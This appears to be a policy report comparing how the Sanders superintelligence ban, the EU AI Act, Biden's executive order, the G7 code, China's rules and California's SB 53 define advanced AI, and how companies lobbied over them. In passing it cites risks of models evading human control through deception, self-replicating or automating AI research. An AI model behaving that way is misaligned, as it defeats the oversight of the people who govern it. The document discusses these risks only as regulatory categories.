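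On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The definition of superintelligence had changed in the three weeks since they announced the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The bill itself includes systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

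The revision could exclude many models. Suppose there are 100 kinds of mental task, and a model equals people at 40, beats them at 20 and does worse at the other 40. It would probably have counted as superintelligent under the summary, because it matches or exceeds people at 60 kinds of task, which is surely a broad range. It would not count under the bill, because it beats people at only 20.

But the bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill lists six such traits and that any one is enough. The first is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development".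 Anyone who broke the ban, whether on purpose or recklessly, could face up to 20 years in prison.

Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. The sponsors' press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

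The sponsors might not regard this as a mistake. If a system that speeds up AI research could lead to superintelligence, a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. They also want to pause work on the most advanced systems, which the bill's official summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the pause would also cover some models trained with too little computation to count as frontier models there. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

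The stronger criticism is that the bill's name could mislead voters. Someone who hears of a ban on superintelligence will probably imagine a future machine far cleverer than any person, and may not realise that the bill would ban products already on sale. Companies have used "AGI" to make their work sound grander than any existing product, and the bill's sponsors have similarly used the name of a frightening future system for a law that would apply to present ones.

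Casar has since called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would at least name an activity that inspectors could look for in a laboratory. It would also need to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill mentions only once and does not define.

### Are today's models AGI?

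Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition, and some definitions give a particular person or body the power to decide. The table applies four tests to the strongest models of late 2026, which can do a great deal of expert work in mathematics and programming but cannot by themselves nurse a patient or repair a roof. The third test comes from a 2023 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, graded systems on a scale from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman".

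| Test | Do today's strongest models pass? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Probably not if physical work counts; arguable if only mental work does | OpenAI |
| The reported profit test, 2023 | Not shown | OpenAI, when the test applied |
| Google DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Yes at the "Emerging" level; disputed at higher ones | Whoever chooses the tasks |
| The first precursor trait in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Yes, by the sponsors' own account | Federal officials, prosecutors and juries |

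The charter's definition of AGI covers all economically valuable work, including manual work. If 40% of that work needed hands, a model without a capable robot would have to outperform people at more than 50 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or about 83% of mental work, to qualify. When Fortune described OpenAI's definition in 2025, it referred to "cognitive tasks" and required a system only to match people at them. Under that version, the same model would need to equal people at just over half of mental work. These two small changes in wording could move the arrival of AGI by years.

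The profit test is the least useful. In his April 2026 principles, Altman described OpenAI's revenue as "relatively small" beside the huge amounts of computing it was buying, which does not suggest $100 billion in profits. But profits depend on the company's prices and costs, and OpenAI could change its prices without changing what its models can do.

DeepMind's researchers had the most practical idea, which was to replace a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. They had already placed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at the "Emerging" level, which requires a system to equal or somewhat exceed an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. But they did not specify which tasks to use or how many make a system general, so two laboratories could choose different tasks and place the same model at different levels.

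The precursor test is the easiest of the four to pass and has by far the heaviest consequences. A developer could ignore a DeepMind grade it disagreed with, but could go to prison if a prosecutor interpreted "greatly accelerate" differently. Under the contract, a panel of experts would have had to examine a declaration of AGI before Microsoft lost any money. A criminal ban needs a test at least as careful, such as a measured reduction in the human labour needed for a set research project, which developers could check before they began.

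## What happened where governments chose their own terms?

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and sets extra requirements for those "with systemic risk". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "dual-use foundation models", the G7 group of rich democracies referred to "advanced AI systems", and China's main rules concern "generative AI". If a label like "frontier AI" has much influence on policy, governments that used other words should have different rules.

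### A product law and a model with no fixed purpose

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The design came from EU product-safety law, which puts most of the responsibility on the manufacturer of the finished product. A company that supplied only a pre-trained model had few duties beyond cooperating with whoever built a system on it.

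If a law regulates products by their intended use, a kettle's maker can say what the kettle is for, but the developer of a language model cannot list its uses, because one customer may use it to write poems and another to rank job applicants. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating such models by intended use to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

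National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, which a different country chairs every six months. In late 2021 Slovenia proposed excluding general-purpose AI from the Act. France, which took over in 2022, proposed extending some high-risk duties to it. Under the Czech chair, ministers agreed in December 2022 to extend them but left the details for later. Kutterer notes that a developer could still have escaped the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

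The EU was using "general-purpose AI" in its drafts more than a year before Anderljung and colleagues defined "frontier AI" in July 2023, so it cannot have taken its term from them.

### What the companies asked for

In 2022 OpenAI's main concern in Brussels was the label "high-risk". Its staff met European Commission officials in June, and in September it sent them a seven-page paper. Perrigo obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it acknowledged that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that chose to use AI in high-risk ways.

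OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified AI systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work. The European Parliament left that amendment out of the text it adopted in June 2023, and did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views.

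The Parliament created a separate category for "foundation models". OpenAI told Perrigo it supported this category, which let it avoid the label it disliked but still carried broad duties. Developers would have had to work with independent experts to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

That October, negotiators were considering a stricter tier for "very capable" foundation models. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google opposed using computation to define that tier. It gave the example of two models trained with equal computation, only one of which had been carefully tested for safety, and argued that regulators should judge models by their performance, as cars are judged in crash tests. It also thought compulsory outside testing was disproportionate and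 wanted a code of practice written with industry. Google had helped found the Frontier Model Forum three months earlier, so it was willing to call its models "frontier", but it opposed a legal category for them based on computation.

### Three governments and two start-ups

On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that could have removed foundation models from the Act's binding rules. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, with penalties only after repeated breaches. Developers would publish the results of bias studies and technical information about their models. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI "rather than in the technology itself", and cited the G7's Hiroshima Process as the basis for the code.

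Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes much of this to two start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Mistral was seven months old, and its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. He had called for more AI regulation while in office, but in 2023 he helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies warning that the Act would endanger Europe's "technological sovereignty". Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. Its lobbying papers argued for regulating applications rather than models, and the German government then argued the same.

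This is good evidence that the start-ups had access to the governments, and in the German case the arguments also match, but it does not establish that the start-ups changed the governments' minds. The Commission's own 2021 draft had regulated uses, Google was making the same case, and both governments wanted European rivals to the American companies. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and some members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf, though the investment alone doesn't show whether it had.

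The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The Commission proposed a weaker text that kept the tiers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It dropped most of the Parliament's broad duties, including checks on fundamental rights, but kept binding rules for the most capable models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

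Negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations of training computation and settled on 10^25, which is 10,000 times the lowest option. When the European Parliament voted in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model above the threshold, GPT-4.

### What "systemic risk" means

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the final Act no longer uses "foundation model" as a category. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

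The stricter tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This category is very close to "frontier AI", which the Bletchley Declaration had defined with almost the same comparison five weeks before the deal. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks as the large-scale harm that could come from the "most advanced" models of the day, or from any other models with as great an impact.

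But the legal test is more flexible than those in American frontier laws. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though its developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and amend the threshold as technology changes. It could therefore designate a model like DeepSeek's V3, trained with about a third as much computation, if its abilities or impact were great enough. A Californian regulator could not bring the same model under that state's frontier law.

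Kutterer traces much of this design to other EU laws, which also supplied the term "systemic risk". The Digital Services Act already gave all online platforms basic duties and the largest ones extra duties to manage such risks, and the Digital Markets Act let companies contest their classification. The compute test for identifying the most capable models came from the frontier debate, and Kutterer notes that it resembles the one Anderljung and colleagues had suggested.

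Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. That phrase may matter more than the name. Kutterer objected that most of the dangers OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, including bias and disinformation, had already appeared in smaller models. A strict reading could therefore exclude these risks, however much harm they did. But the European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation among the risks that deserve attention.

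### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, governments and campaigners. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires a written framework much like Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

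Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a large population.

It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each of the four, the company defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and decides which levels it will accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not proceed with development or release until it has reduced the risk.

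Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that a model was involved, and a death within ten days.

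The Code is stricter than the American state laws because it requires a company to stop when the risk is unacceptable. But the company still defines "acceptable", so one with a high tolerance for risk could go ahead where a cautious one would have to stop.

An early draft also required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The final Code dropped that requirement, although developers must still consider whether such discrimination is a systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies weakened the Code, and quotes a confidential Meta paper that called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Lobbying may well have contributed to the change, but the drafters also had a legal reason to leave out discrimination, since biased decisions are not specific to the most capable models.

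### Who can enforce it

Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

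Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model, according to the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests and request access to the source code, according to the Commission's *Article 92*. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

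### Biden's dual-use models

"Dual-use foundation model" combines Stanford's term "foundation model" with "dual-use", an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. Biden's order of 30 October 2023 applied it to broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities.

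The order gave making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to build, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control as examples of such risks. The July paper on frontier AI had included all three. It described models evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order used the same phrase with "or" instead of "and". Until officials wrote a permanent technical definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure the paper had used as an example. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23.

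So a government could adopt most of the frontier definition without using the word "frontier". The duties were lighter than the paper had proposed. Developers had to report their training plans, protections against model theft and safety test results to the Commerce Department, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, an existing law that lets presidents collect information from industry. A licensing system would almost certainly have needed a new law from Congress, regardless of what he called the models.

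Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished a permanent reporting rule. The term "dual-use foundation model" has since had little role in American regulation. Three state laws have adopted the 10^26 threshold, but they call the same kind of model "frontier".

### The G7 and a list that travelled

Also on 30 October 2023, the G7 published a code of conduct from its Hiroshima Process for organisations developing "advanced AI systems". The term includes the most advanced foundation models and generative systems, but the code gives no threshold or precise definition. Governments did not need one because the code is voluntary. In it, the G7 asks developers to test for and reduce risks, publish information about their models' limits, protect the models from theft and help people identify AI-generated content.

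The G7 code's list of risks is broader than Biden's, covering bias, disinformation and violations of privacy as well as weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act contains much of the same list and attributes it to unnamed "international approaches". The two texts share a passage of about thirty words about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". EU legislators almost certainly copied the passage from the G7 code or from a common draft.

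Parts of the list appeared even earlier, in voluntary commitments from seven AI companies that the White House published in July 2023. The companies promised to examine how their systems might lower "barriers to entry" for weapons development and whether models could "self-replicate". Both ideas reappear in very similar words in the G7 code and the EU recital. Counting uses of "frontier" in the Act would not reveal this connection.

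### Translating China's terms

Chinese officials and companies usually call the underlying technology a *da moxing*, or "large model". The main rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, instead use the term "generative AI services". The rules cover services that produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's size. They exempt research and internal tools that the public cannot use.

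The risks are different too. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect personal data. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical document for these assessments, providers should show that a model refuses at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

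English readers can easily misjudge how close this vocabulary is to the American one, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English translations usually call the 2024 document "security" requirements, but the committee that wrote it used the same word in the title of its "AI Safety Governance Framework", published the same year. The non-binding framework discusses some dangers familiar from Western frontier policy, including weapons and loss of control.

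The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". When China's Politburo called for attention to its development in April 2023, translators who chose "AGI" made the Communist Party appear to share OpenAI's goal, while "general-purpose AI" suggested a much more ordinary one. A month later, the city of Beijing issued a plan that used the same term and dealt largely with computing power, training data and uses for large models, which fits "general-purpose AI" better. A speech translated with "AGI" is therefore weak evidence that China has joined a race to build it.

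### The texts side by side

The table adds California's SB 53, which does use "frontier", for comparison.

| Text and term | Covers | Risks that count | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code: "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" | The most capable models; presumed above 10^25 operations | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation; others if systemic | Assess and reduce risks, follow a framework, report incidents | The Commission, with fines; usually outside evaluators under the Code |
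| Biden's order: "dual-use foundation model" | Potentially dangerous models; at first, above 10^26 or 10^23 for biology | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control and similar threats | Report plans, security measures and test results | The Commerce Department received the reports |
| G7 code: "advanced AI systems" | The most advanced models, with no threshold | Much the same, plus bias, privacy and disinformation | Voluntary testing, openness and security | No regulator; companies can report on themselves through the OECD |
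| China's 2023 measures: "generative AI services" | Services open to the public, whatever the model's size | Political content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property | Control training data and output; file and assess influential services | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| SB 53: "frontier model" | Foundation models above 10^26 | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage from listed causes | Publish and follow a framework, if large; report incidents | The state, with fines for large developers |

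The Western texts name different categories but cover mostly the same leading developers, and the main risks they share are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They differ more in what developers must do and who can punish them if they don't. Those differences match the institutions' powers more closely than the terms they chose. The G7 cannot fine a company, Biden could collect information without a new law, and the EU already had a system for testing products and taking dangerous ones off the market.

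Applying the EU's Act to the three hypothetical companies from the American laws shows how much the older European approach matters. The rich and poor developers, whose models were trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, would both be in the EU's stricter tier, because revenue does not affect the classification. The hiring-software company would be in neither general-purpose category if its model only ranked applicants. But the Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, so the company would have to manage risks, check its data and allow for human oversight. Those duties, which a 2026 amendment postponed until December 2027, come from the part of the Act that regulates uses, so they would apply even if the EU had called its most capable models "frontier".

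The name "general-purpose" did make it easier for the EU to give all general models basic duties and add more for a few, because it covers ordinary models as well as the best ones. A law limited to "frontier" models would need a second category to cover the ordinary ones. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for legislators, treats definitions as choices that can greatly affect a law's scope and enforcement. The European case supports that more for definitions, such as the requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, than for names.

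The effect of a term is hard to isolate in these cases, because no government changed only the word while keeping the same institutions, advisers and aims. The same companies and many of the same experts advised Washington, Brussels and the G7, which helps explain why their lists of risks are so alike. China's rules differ far more, but so do its political system and the job of its lead regulator, which already policed online content. The EU comes closest to a case where only the word changed. Its Parliament wrote broad duties for "foundation models" in June 2023, and the final duties for the most capable models were narrower. However, months of lobbying and the objections of three large member states explain that change better than the new name does.

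## Did companies push these words into law, or did legislators reach for them?

AI companies had many chances to influence the rules in Washington, Sacramento, London and Brussels. Critics call the result regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has shaped rules to suit itself at the public's expense. Supporting that charge requires separate evidence that companies changed the policy and that the change harmed the public.

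### What 17 interviews found

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied industry influence on American AI policy. Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, asking which channels of influence mattered most. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and think-tank experts. Most were American, and four of the interviews were with people from the EU or Britain. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

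| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and shaping what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
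| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the channel of influence closest to the spread of labels. One think-tank executive said that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the White House's 2023 commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Another thought the most important stage might come before anyone drafts a bill, because how the issue is framed then determines what the draft looks like.

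Most of the interviewees did not think capture had already happened in the United States. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that protect established firms, the kind of capture the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971. In his theory, incumbents welcome licences and similar burdens because newcomers cannot afford them. Only three of Wei's interviews discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one economist thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

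The counts show how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. An expert may know that a lobbyist met a senator, but can rarely know what the senator would have done otherwise. Wei also showed interviewees a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and the interviews took place before the main fights over state frontier laws.

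Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Influence over public debate and knowledge was one of the two most common categories, along with evading or contesting existing laws. This supports what Wei's interviewees said about agenda-setting, but journalists write about conflict and scandal more than routine meetings, so the articles are a poor guide to how common each mechanism is.

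Birhane and colleagues found three arguments most often: regulation stifles innovation, regulation is red tape, and the national interest is at stake. All three are familiar arguments against regulation in general. If these are the industry's main arguments, warnings about dangerous frontier models can be only part of how companies influence policy.

### Meetings, testimony and promises in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to say in plain English what rules they would make if they were in charge. In response, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. An IBM executive who also testified wanted the government to regulate uses of AI instead.

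Congress never created the agency. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be "disastrous".

The White House commitments of July 2023 are better evidence that companies shaped official language. The administration called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May, and announced the commitments on 21 July with those four companies and three others. Many of the promises applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every product then on sale. The same four companies defined frontier models in much the same way when they founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later. Nobody has published the drafts, so it is unclear which side proposed the limit, but the companies had to agree to it because the commitments were voluntary.

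In Britain, Rishi Sunak met Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on 24 May 2023, and announced the Bletchley summit two weeks later. On 12 June he said the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The government needed that access for its taskforce, so it had a reason to keep the companies content. But the taskforce took its definition of frontier AI from a think tank's post, so the meetings probably influenced the wording less than they influenced who attended the summit and what the government could ask of the companies.

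Lobbying also grew quickly. According to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. Industry hired 85% of them. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. American disclosure forms list the amount spent and the topic, sometimes with a bill number, but not the wording a lobbyist asked for.

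*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials listen to the dominant companies because they know they lack the companies' expertise. A legislator who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon may have to rely on tests run by its developer, which has an interest in the answer. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, for instance, supported its case for SB 53 with a state report that cited companies' own findings of "concerning capability jumps".

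### Companies that fought their own vocabulary

Most of the companies that promoted the word "frontier" fought California's SB 1047, even though the bill had the word in its title and covered only very large models. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that they promoted the word to get laws that suited them.

OpenAI (2024) marked its letter to Wiener "OPPOSE" and asked for federal regulation instead. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI may sincerely have preferred one national law, but Congress had not passed one, so defeating the state bill would leave no such rules. Google and Meta also opposed the bill in long letters (The Markup, 2024). Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the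 bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

The table also includes Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. "Unclear" means the company's own position is poorly documented, often because trade associations spoke for the industry.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal legislation in 2026 |
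|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Preferred national rules | Welcomed the version that Governor Hochul signed | Wants national rules; unclear on the FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed | Criticised an early version, welcomed the signed one | Circulated its own draft |
| Google | Opposed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | Unclear | Unclear; funds a campaign against state AI bills |
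| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | Its founders fund a campaign for national rules that override the states' |

These disagreements show that the industry had no single plan. Stigler's version of capture is also doubtful here, because most of the big developers opposed the bill that would have imposed the heaviest burdens, and all the state bills exempted small companies from most or all duties.

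Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits a milder form of self-interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, since they would have to change little and their competitors would be forced to match them. Anthropic already published a safety framework. According to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, it argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might weaken their safety programmes to compete. Anthropic could have believed that the law would serve both the public and its own commercial interests.

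Advocacy groups, not only companies, promoted this vocabulary. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes Encode, a youth-led non-profit, as one of the main organisers of a coalition of more than 20 groups that supported SB 53. These groups wanted "frontier" rules because they feared catastrophic accidents and misuse.

### How SB 53 became narrower

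The strongest evidence of industry influence on an enacted American frontier law is in an official summary of changes to SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" after the committee first passed it. The opponents were mainly business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while TechNet and two other business associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

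| Provision | Earlier version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Foundation models below the compute threshold | Some covered | Not covered |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general could make them by regulation | A state department can only recommend them |
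| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Assessments of risk from models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

Under the earlier version, a frontier developer with revenues of $300 million would have counted as large, so it would have had to publish a safety framework and, from 2030, pay for audits. The final law requires neither of such a developer. It also adds a provision that overrides local rules on managing catastrophic risk from frontier models, so a city could not impose these requirements itself.

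The companies' supporters and opponents all used the word "frontier" throughout this process. The business groups won concessions on numbers, exemptions and powers. Wei's interviewees had described the same tactic in Europe, where companies tried to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

It is harder to say whether these changes hurt the public. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and he might have vetoed this one if it had kept the audits and the larger fines. If so, there would have been no law without the concessions. But the public would have learned from audits whether companies were following their own frameworks, and the committee's summary describes their removal as a response to opponents, not to evidence that audits would fail.

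### Campaign money in 2026

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four of Wei's interviews in early 2024. By 2026 the industry was funding two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The political network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's election-spending tracker, *Leading the Future*, records $80.8 million in donations to the network. Four people gave about 93% of that total. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

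Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its parent organisation, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and Citation Needed's *Public First* records another $3.2 million from people who work at Anthropic, including $1 million from Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic specified that the company's money could not go to elections. That limits how the gift itself can be used, though it may free other donations for campaigning. Meta separately put $45 million into its own super PAC to fight state AI bills.

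The networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Sledge calculated that they spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores. Public First backed him and spent more, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an opponent of regulation.

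The industry got little from the general election either. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Lists of winning candidates can give a different impression, because a group that mostly supports likely winners will have a high success rate even if its money changes nothing. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

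The money may have had influence even where it failed to win elections. One of Wei's interviewees said that many politicians had taken Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund "like-minded candidates" as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A state legislator who watched the attacks on Bores might decide not to introduce a similar bill, and that decision would not appear in a voting record.

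Leading the Future also campaigns with its own label, asking candidates to support a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls the phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. The phrase suggests more regulation, which the framework would bring only if the federal rules were stronger than the state laws they replaced.

### The bill Anthropic wrote

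On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. The draft is the clearest known case of a company giving American legislators wording for a law on frontier AI.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) cites Politico's finding that the language mirrors California's AI laws, including SB 53. Here, a company borrowed a definition from a legislature but used it for a different purpose. California uses the thresholds to define the risks that developers must assess and report, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act.

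Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a one-in-five chance of helping someone carry out a deadly biological attack within two years. California's law would require a large developer to explain how it handles such a risk. Under the draft, officials would first have to show that the risk was "imminent", and a company's lawyers could argue that two years is too far off to qualify.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an imminently dangerous model by order. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists other weaknesses. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Companies could choose and pay their evaluators, so an evaluator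 that asked difficult questions might lose business. The draft would also override the three state frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

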